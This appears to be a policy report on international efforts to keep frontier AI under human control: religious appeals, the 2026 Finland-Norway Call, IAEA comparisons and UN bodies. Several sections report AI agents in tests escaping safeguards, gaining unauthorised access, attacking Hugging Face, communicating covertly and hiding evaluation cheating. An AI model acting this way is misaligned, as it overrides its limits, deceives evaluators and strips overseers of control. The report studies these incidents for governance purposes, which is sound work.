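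Two pastors close to President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him in May 2025. They welcomed AI that cures diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as quoted in Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They proposed an advisory council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, according to Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims*. Eighteen leaders signed the letter, which said that America could "lead the world in beneficial AI innovation, responsibly", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy at *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Trump could accept these proposals while still trying to win the AI race, and without negotiating with other governments.

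In October 2025 Moore joined Jewish and other Christian leaders in Rome to sign a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. They declared that "humans must agree on our collective moral red line" and not develop superintelligence until it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The statement does not specify who among "humans" would conclude or enforce such an agreement. One signatory, Kristine Torjesen, who heads the Christian science organisation BioLogos, was more explicit about international action in her own article, writing that "the international community must also come together" to ban the use of AI to wage war autonomously.

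The group met again in Athens in 2026 and reaffirmed its statement. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, the group also started Moral Compass, a project that will train religious communities and develop ways to measure how well AI systems match ethical and religious values. The project again focuses on developers' conduct, though such measurements could one day help a regulator.

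*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has much broader backing. The Congress of Christian Leaders, which Moore heads, and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed it alongside trade unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Its demands are also more specific than the churches'. In the full text, republished by Sharing4Good, the endorsers ask for off switches, independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. They would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

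The declaration addresses democratic as well as human control. Its endorsers want major changes to work and civic life to have democratic support, and reject "unilateral corporate or government decree". But it does not call for an agreement among states or specify who would impose the prohibition on superintelligence. The accompanying poll covers only likely voters in the United States, 69 percent of whom wanted such a ban.

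The Future of Life Institute has been involved in many of these appeals. It endorsed the declaration and published the evangelicals' letter, and its own statement of October 2025 set nearly the same two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. It also ran a consultation with the All Africa Conference of Churches and supplied a speaker for a June 2026 webinar described in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Faith* (2026). The similar wording makes the texts weaker evidence that many traditions reached the same conclusion independently, though the religious leaders chose to sign and may well have held these views already.

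### Requests for agreement among states

The World Council of Churches, whose more than 350 member churches are mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, has come closest to asking for what Leo wants. In June 2023 its central committee asked member churches to lobby their own governments for "appropriate regulatory regimes", according to *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023). The committee was seeking national laws in many countries.

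The World Council of Churches' general secretary, Jerry Pillay, went further in his *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). He regretted the "lack of uniform global regulation" and called for regulation by "responsible governments cooperating at the international level". Such cooperation could mean a treaty or an occasional exchange of information, so his request is as open as Leo's "framework". Pillay was more specific about weapons. The Council belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a "global pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons", and he called this the most concrete expression of Leo's wish to disarm AI.

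Pillay also said that human control of weapons requires operators to "fully comprehend" a system's capabilities, limits and possible consequences. Read literally, this would exclude many weapons that a person supervises closely, because even the engineers who train a modern AI model cannot fully explain its behaviour. Governments negotiating a ban would probably have to accept a lower standard of understanding.

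In June 2026 the Council signed a statement asking companies and governments to "cease supplying" AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare* (Palombaro, 2026) reported 226 signatories, while *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (Independent Catholic News) reported over 100 organisations. The signatories released the statement before diplomats met in Geneva to discuss military AI. Any state or company could do what it asks without waiting for the others.

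The G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious groups that meets alongside the G20, has also appealed to states. Its recommendations include a ban on autonomous weapons and free or cheap AI for poorer countries, according to Wadsworth's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026). The Forum addressed them to the American presidency of the G20, whose priorities favour faster development. The Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) seeks "constructive policy dialogue with the Trump Administration", which may explain why the Forum tied its requests to growth and access.

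Calls for international agreements on AI are hard to find in recent Anglican, Orthodox and Muslim statements. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists a speech on superintelligence by the Bishop of Hereford in the House of Lords, and King Charles III, the Church of England's supreme governor, has since hosted private talks on AI. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow warned of apocalyptic risks in 2024. Malaysia's government has worked on a national framework for AI that complies with Islamic law. Kirill's church and the China Christian Council both belong to the World Council of Churches. This gives the Council members in Russia and China, two of the states that matter most to an agreement, but neither member is in a position to campaign against its own government.

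### Religious pressure and the landmine ban

Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, has likened AI-powered drones to landmines because both strike indiscriminately, Cyprus Mail reported. The campaign to ban landmines is also one of the clearest cases of churches helping to bring about a treaty.

Six medical, humanitarian, veterans' and human-rights groups, none of them churches, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Religious organisations joined later. Many ran clinics and aid projects in mined countries, so they had close contact with victims. In Cambodia, for example, the Jesuit Refugee Service helped survivors to campaign. One survivor, Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in December 1997. That month 122 states signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in Ottawa, and it entered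 into force in March 1999.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price credited a broad network of campaigners with making governments justify landmines, a weapon they had long taken for granted. Churches were part of that network. The Red Cross supplied medical evidence and published a study in which military officers questioned how useful the mines were. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, moved the negotiations out of a forum where any state could block them and set a deadline of little more than a year. American churches supported the treaty, but the United States did not sign because its government wanted an exception for mines in Korea and the other negotiators refused.

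A similar campaign on AI would have fewer victims to present, at least for the dangers of frontier models. A landmine survivor can show a diplomat what the weapon did, but the worst harm that religious leaders fear from superintelligence has not happened, so they would be asking governments to act on a forecast.

### Jubilee 2000 and the politicians who could block a deal

Churches played a larger part in Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel the debts of the poorest countries by the millennium. The name came from the jubilee in the Book of Leviticus, when the Israelites were to free slaves and return land every fiftieth year. In May 1998 about 70,000 people, many of them from churches, formed a human chain around the centre of Birmingham, where the leaders of the G8 (the G7 and Russia) were meeting. At their next summit, in Cologne in June 1999, the leaders agreed on faster and deeper relief,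 but not the complete cancellation of unpayable debts that the campaign had asked for. By the end of 2000, 22 countries had qualified for the relief.

Joshua Busby, another political scientist, studied how the campaign won over the politicians who could have stopped it. In *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007), he credits religious language with reaching American conservatives who disliked foreign aid. The singer Bono spoke about the Bible's teaching on poverty to one of them, Senator Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Congress approved $435 million for debt relief in 2000. Japan, a large creditor with few Christians, agreed to debt relief partly out of concern for its international standing.

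Busby also stressed what debt relief cost creditors. They gave up far less than the face value of the loans, because the debtors were never going to repay much of the money. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had set up a relief programme in 1996, before the largest protests, so the churches were pushing to expand an existing policy. In both campaigns, governments gave up something of limited value to them, whereas the US and Chinese governments both expect frontier AI to bring wealth and military strength.

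The Helms case is still relevant to an AI treaty because ratification in the United States needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Some Republicans would almost certainly have to agree, and evangelical leaders have more influence with them than the Pope or the World Council of Churches. Some American Christians would oppose a treaty because they fear a world authority, so a request from leaders they trust would matter more. Moore and Rodriguez have their trust and have access to the president, but their letter asked him for an advisory council.

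## The September 2026 call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders took a cautious step towards an international agreement on frontier AI with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a text of fewer than 300 words. Few religious leaders have asked states for such an agreement. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping of China. The Call is a political declaration that sets up no agency and leaves governments to negotiate the technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026).

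### The reasons and the principle

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives two main reasons for acting now, one of which is that AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The leaders name no company, but after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both reported break-ins by their own models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

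Their other reason is the warning from leading scientists and executives that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10 percent. A government that dismisses these forecasts as guesswork can still accept the first reason, because the break-ins have already happened.

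The call's central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Direction, oversight and control correspond closely to the three parts of human control. The leaders add that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. States must already obey international law, so this adds no new duty, but the leaders' statement is a reminder that the law also covers AI in war and in attacks on foreign computers.

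The leaders mention neither democracy nor human rights. They want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, which concerns fairness between states rather than citizens' say over their own governments. The narrower wording let the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, monarchies with little electoral accountability, join Denmark and Canada.

### The three requests

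The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product will miss much that a developer sees, such as how the model behaves with its safeguards off.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies. A company can require its own staff to run tests, but only a government can require an unwilling company to do so, and the signatories do not promise to pass such a law. Requiring companies to test models before release also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

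The leaders ask governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, for common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents. If one laboratory's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, for example, a prompt report lets other laboratories fix the same flaw. The leaders also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. Kenya's government could then judge a model without relying on its developer's claims. The signatories could begin this work among themselves, but they would depend on foreign companies for many of the incident reports.

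The last request is for UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This wording is weak because governments can explore an idea for years, and an institution could enable verification without employing any inspectors. Stubb was firmer in his own comments, encouraging UN members to act so that such bodies would exist.

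If states had set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and evaluators found that a new model had reached it, the institution would inform its members and call a meeting. The leaders do not propose any automatic consequence, so the states might ask the company to delay the release, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or do nothing. A meeting would still be an improvement for most governments, which now learn about a model's abilities when its maker chooses to announce them. To be useful, the meeting would have to happen within days, and the company would have to hand over its test results first.

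Some news reports made this institution sound stronger than it is. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, included a fact box describing a body that would summon states that cross the agreed limits. In the text of the call, the thresholds apply to AI models, and states consult one another when a model crosses them. The Swiss financial site cash wrote of binding standards, but the leaders did not use the word "binding".

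### Who signed

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries, although many newspapers reported 21 or 22 countries. Twenty-one of the signatories lead or represent the 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The other is the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

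| Signed as | Leaders at the launch |
|---|---|
| Head of state | Alexander Stubb (Finland), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), William Ruto (Kenya), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Prime minister or chancellor | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Petteri Orpo (Finland), Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
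| Foreign minister | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates, where he is also deputy prime minister) |
| President of the European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen |

Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's 27 members, and only eight of them had a leader on the list. The Greek technology site Infocom noted that France, Italy and Poland were missing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed either.

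The Call remains open to other leaders. KOSMO's *KI außer Kontrolle* reported that Austria has joined. France has reportedly joined too, but KOSMO still counted it among the absent countries, along with the United States, China and Britain. Britain's absence is awkward because Støre wants its G20 presidency to take up the initiative. Prime Minister Burnham had announced that same week that he hoped to broker his own global agreement.

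No leading frontier AI company is headquartered in a country that signed at the launch. The signatories still have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Emirates finance and host large data centres, and every leading American developer wants European customers. But the leaders did not offer or threaten to use this leverage.

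Wong said Singapore had signed because the risks cross borders and "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". The Call also suited Albanese's wider campaign. He was in New York to seek a seat for Australia on the UN Security Council, and argued that middle-sized countries should have more influence over the global response to AI, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026).

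### Why the leaders did not ask for a slowdown

Days before the launch, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. The political leaders asked for less than these executives did. The organisers told Politico, in an interview that Infocom summarised, that they wanted to concentrate on managing the risks. Stubb said that neither he nor Støre took a doomsday view of AI. He was worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems used in lethal attacks. He thought the benefits could be far greater if AI was used properly, for example in treating disease.

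The organisers also wanted the United States and China to join. Trump had just said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and a request to slow down would have given him an easy reason to refuse. That is probably part of why the organisers left it out, but he still did not join.

The two organisers may also have differed in emphasis. In the Finnish press release, Stubb says countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and should cooperate. In the Norwegian version, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote, the third option is to slow development, so he appears to reject slowing down. Støre said the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control. If people are already losing control, his condition would require a slowdown, but he did not say how to determine whether they are.

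They left the form of the institution open for a similar reason. Stubb prefers a new body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Enikos' *AI*. He said he did not want governments to reject the idea merely because it involved the UN, which Enikos took as a reference to Trump. *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, gives the same account. Støre suggested the G7 and the G20 as more focused places to start. Guterres, whose organisation would be the natural home for such a body, welcomed the Call.

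### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Støre has also compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

The checks are based on safeguards agreements between the agency and individual states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude one. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then visit the sites, compare the accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and review footage from cameras they have installed. They look for missing amounts that the agency considers significant, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would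 need for a first bomb.

At first the inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. In 1991 they learned that Iraq, whose declared material they had been checking for years, had been running a secret weapons programme. States then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. Each state decides whether to accept it, and about 140 have.

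The inspectors cannot punish anyone. If they find a violation, the agency's director general takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The board can demand that the government correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

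The results have been mixed. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. It also reported North Korea in 1993 and 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The agency had detected the problem in time, but the states it warned could not agree on an effective response.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

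An AI institution could usefully separate finding facts from deciding what to do about them, as nuclear inspection does. When inspectors report missing plutonium, governments receive a technical finding from a body to which nearly all of them belong, rather than an accusation from a rival. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the other's assessment of its models, but both might listen to evaluators they had chosen together.

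The Call also has a counterpart to the nuclear bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Kenya and South Africa might likewise be more willing to support common rules that came with expertise and access to AI.

Critics of the comparison often stress that companies make frontier AI, while the IAEA deals with states. This difference is smaller than it looks. Private companies own many nuclear plants, and they admit the agency's inspectors because their governments have agreed to it. The American and Chinese governments could place the same obligation on their AI companies. AI companies would be harder to supervise, because they can spread their work over data centres in several countries, while a power company cannot move its reactor.

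The differences in what inspectors would check are more serious. A theft of plutonium shows up in the accounts because the store holds less than before. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so counting files would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to monitor something else, such as the chips that companies use for training.

The thresholds for AI are also less settled than the 8-kilogram figure, which rests on physics and has lasted for decades. A model's measured ability depends on the test, the software tools it can use and the skill of the people prompting it, and a developer can improve all three after the evaluation. More than two years after the Seoul summit, the 22 leaders still named no thresholds.

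Judit Bayer, who has proposed a small but enforceable international AI body (Bayer 2025), considers the IAEA comparison "only partially valid" because AI development is decentralised and fast. She is right about speed, since a reactor takes years to build and new models appear every few months. Decentralisation is a weaker objection for the most advanced AI, because a few companies in a few countries develop it, as Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, pointed out when he justified the Call.

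The idea of an IAEA for AI is older than the Call. An article from CIRSD, a policy institute, lists supporters from the AI world, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the critic Gary Marcus, and nuclear specialists on the other side, such as Ian Stewart and Matt Korda. This division should concern the organisers, because the people who know nuclear inspection best seem the least convinced that it would work for AI.

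The greatest difference is in which countries the institution would inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires inspections in all the others. Those five accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI institution would find little to inspect in Iceland or Moldova and would have to work mainly in the United States and China, which are two of those five. If it reported either one to the Security Council, that country could veto any penalty.

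Albanese has gone further than the text he signed by asking the United States and China to agree to a global pact on AI similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pact would at least bind the right countries. But the nuclear treaty mostly restrains states that had no nuclear weapons when they joined, while Albanese wants to limit the two countries that already lead in AI.

### Critics who want faster or stronger action

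Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim of the Call but told a news agency, as cash reported, that politicians had misunderstood the problem. He said they were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European rules and laws against computer attacks, and to hold developers liable. He argued that the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

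Micaelsen came closest to answering this objection on the day of the launch, when an NRK interviewer asked him what a call changes. He acknowledged that the question was fair, but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool they have. He saw no other solution for a technology with global consequences that so few companies control.

Spielkamp is right that governments need not wait for a treaty. The EU can already fine makers of general-purpose models anywhere in the world if they sell in Europe and break its AI Act. His proposal for criminal penalties is less certain to work, because hacking laws usually require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that an executive intended an AI agent to escape from a test. Negligence claims fit such cases better. His approach also depends on the US government almost as much as the organisers' does, since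 most of the executives are subject to American law. Governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate, so his criticism applies mainly to leaders who treat the negotiations as a reason to wait.

The Future of Life Institute asked for measures that every country could adopt at once. Aguirre, its head, wants companies to obtain a licence before they develop a system and another before they release it. These licences would cover the testing stage, which the Call's first request largely misses. He also wants executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and companies that fail basic safety requirements to be barred from national markets. He wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. On 28 September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call itself and urged immediate pressure on companies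 to limit recursive self-improvement.

Stubb and Støre's preference for cooperation over confrontation is a partial reply. They want the United States and China to join talks, and a threat to shut American products out of 20 countries could end those talks. But both governments may stay away regardless, and the signatories would then have given up their leverage for nothing. A halt would also need a definition, because programmers at every leading company already use AI to write code. Regulators would have to decide how much of that work people must still do themselves.

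More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium, or temporary halt, on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Under a moratorium, governments would not need to decide which individual abilities are too dangerous, but they would still have to define a frontier model and agree when to lift the halt. The moratorium would also have to include the United States and China from the first day. The organisers of the call led by Finland and Norway have said they want to manage the technology's risks, not stop its development, so they and their critics disagree about the aim as well as the method.

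Nick Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, agrees with the organisers that no government can regulate AI alone. But he told NBC News that keeping control of frontier models would take diplomatic, political and financial capital as well as statements, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*. The Call includes no budget, secretariat or date for a next meeting.

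### The scientists' letter and the EU's reply

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, published a narrower proposal. They asked for an international body to oversee how companies contain advanced models capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public.

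The scientists want frontier models to be under independent oversight and, at first, "air-gapped", meaning that the computers running them have no connection to outside networks. This directly addresses the summer's break-ins, in which models got out of poorly sealed test environments. It is also easier for inspectors to check a building's network connections than to agree on what the model inside can do and whether it is dangerous. But testing would be slower and less realistic, because testers could not see how a model behaves with internet access.

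They asked organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal system. This request partly answers Spielkamp's complaint that a treaty would take years. But the containment would be voluntary, and the scientists themselves argued that voluntary commitments are not enough.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters four days earlier that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Call's requests to companies are similar but not legally binding.

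Virkkunen's claim is stronger for models on sale in Europe than for those still inside a laboratory. The Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so one that an American developer only tests or uses internally may fall outside them. Such a model can still attack a European hospital's computers from a test environment in California. Von der Leyen, who heads the Commission in which Virkkunen serves, had signed the Call less than three weeks before.

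## The United Nations: scientific panel, dialogue and Security Council

Stubb wants to place a new AI institution within the UN, which already has two bodies for AI. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither can set standards, inspect companies or order anyone to stop.

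### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality, so the United States and China can have only two each, although most leading developers are based there. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

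The members review existing research and do not run experiments. They publish one report a year, with shorter "thematic briefs" when they think them necessary. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments that a safeguard fails but not which law to pass. At an Assembly session in June 2026, an EU diplomat asked the co-chairs how they would tell governments that a finding clearly called for action without overstepping this mandate (*EU Statement*, 2026). She also asked how they would handle conflicts of interest, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

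The Panel has more freedom than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. No UN body reviews or approves the AI Panel's findings, so its members can publish quickly and bluntly. But governments can dispute those findings more easily than a climate statement they approved, because none of them, including the United States and China, has committed itself to the Panel's conclusions.

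The Dialogue is held for up to two days a year alongside another UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. Ministers speak, the Panel presents its report, and companies, academics and campaigners take part. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which states do not negotiate or adopt. The first attempt at an agreed text comes with the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, when that Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI.

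Both bodies must leave out military AI. UNRIC has described the Panel as an early warning system for threats that include autonomous weapons, but the Assembly's text does not allow the Panel to cover them. The boundary is awkward for frontier AI because soldiers and civilians can use the same model. The Panel may study a case in which a company's agents break into a hospital's network during a test, but not one in which an army uses the same agents to break in.

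The UN General Assembly adopted the rules without a vote, so no state formally opposed them. When it appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States forced a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The Panel still includes an American, Martha Palmer, as well as Jian Wang of China. Its work must be supported by existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies in the session that begins in September 2027.

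### The July report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Panel started work in March 2026 and had about four months to write its preliminary report. When the United Nations (2026) released it on 1 July, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, either by itself or through malicious users. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and a full version is due in 2027.

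The Panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The dilemma is an argument for acting on incomplete evidence, though the Panel's members are not allowed to recommend any particular action. Guterres was free to do so, and at the launch he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He argued that if governments delayed agreeing on common rules, they and the public would lose their influence over where AI leads.

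Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The EU's speech, published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke of harm to children and of AI systems that search power grids for weaknesses. He wanted decisions based on independent science, timely sharing of information, and preparation for cross-border emergencies. He did not ask for a treaty or a new regulator. He said success would mean more clarity about the opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together, a standard the meeting could meet without any state promising anything.

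Developing countries have generally put access to AI first. In UN negotiations the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often acts with China, presses for training, finance and technology, and for an equal part in writing the rules. The Dialogue's mandate reflects these priorities, listing open-source software, computing capacity in poorer countries and the gap between rich and poor as topics alongside safe systems and human oversight. Commenting on the Panel's report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI brings benefits where institutions, skills and data already exist and can leave other communities dependent on systems built without them in mind.

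A government whose clinics have no AI tools may reasonably care more about getting some than about whether a laboratory in California can stop its newest model, but it cannot protect itself if that model escapes. Because the mandate covers both problems in just two days a year, and the only written outcome is a co-chairs' summary, neither group of countries had to make concessions in Geneva to get something from the other.

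### The September warning

The EU had asked in June how a body that reports once a year could keep up with AI. On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face, about two months after the companies disclosed the attack. The agents in OpenAI's test had bypassed the test's safeguards and gained internet and administrator access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not meant for communication between agents. They also hid attempts to cheat in the evaluation.

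The Panel distinguishes misaligned behaviour from ordinary error in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and better training can often reduce such mistakes. A misaligned system works consistently towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, so improving its planning can make matters worse by making it more effective at reaching that goal.

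Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions are met together: it has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. All three came together in the summer, he said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In principle, removing any one of them would have prevented the attack. Companies are unlikely to give up capability, because it is what they sell, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's goals. The remaining option is to change the environment, meaning the barriers around the system.

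Network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response to the attack all failed, and the Panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stronger barriers might not hold agents that can understand and plan around them, which is why the Panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

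The evidence for neglected cybersecurity is stronger than the evidence about the agents' goals. Anyone who examines the network can see that the isolation failed, but researchers have to infer the agents' goals from messages and behaviour, and OpenAI held the original records. Bengio replied that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that future systems will stay controllable.

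The brief reviews methods from other high-risk fields but, in line with the mandate, does not recommend specific laws. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards in aviation and medicine, and warned that even these may not be enough for more capable agents. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one organisation could spread across borders.

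### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

The next day, 22 September, Guterres went further than both the Panel and the 22 leaders who had signed the call for control. In his last address to the General Assembly, he asked governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", as quoted by Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*. The leaders had avoided asking for slower development. Guterres raised the idea but did not propose a pause, a speed limit or a way of deciding when development had become too fast.

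His other requests give some idea of the "conditions" he had in mind. He wanted the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. These measures could make it easier for each country to slow down. If American and Chinese officials knew how advanced each other's models were, neither government would have to assume the worst.

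He also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight". Such frameworks usually set out how an organisation finds, measures and reduces risks. The United States government published a voluntary one for companies in 2023. Independent oversight would make the international version stronger, provided companies had to open their records to the overseers.

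According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, Guterres compared the task with the Cold War, when nuclear rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and control escalation. He thought it should be easy to agree that children must not become test subjects for unregulated systems and that machines must not make life-and-death decisions. Trump told the Assembly the same day that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Xi did not attend.

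Guterres had called for global governance of AI for years, and some of his proposals became institutions. In 2023 the UN set up a 39-member advisory body, which in 2024 recommended a scientific panel to study AI and a global dialogue to discuss it. Governments accepted both, but he has not persuaded them to create a body that checks what companies do. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for pacing.

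### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023 and has returned to the subject every year since. France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The Council also heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Their companies included the one whose agents had carried out the summer's attack and the one that was attacked.

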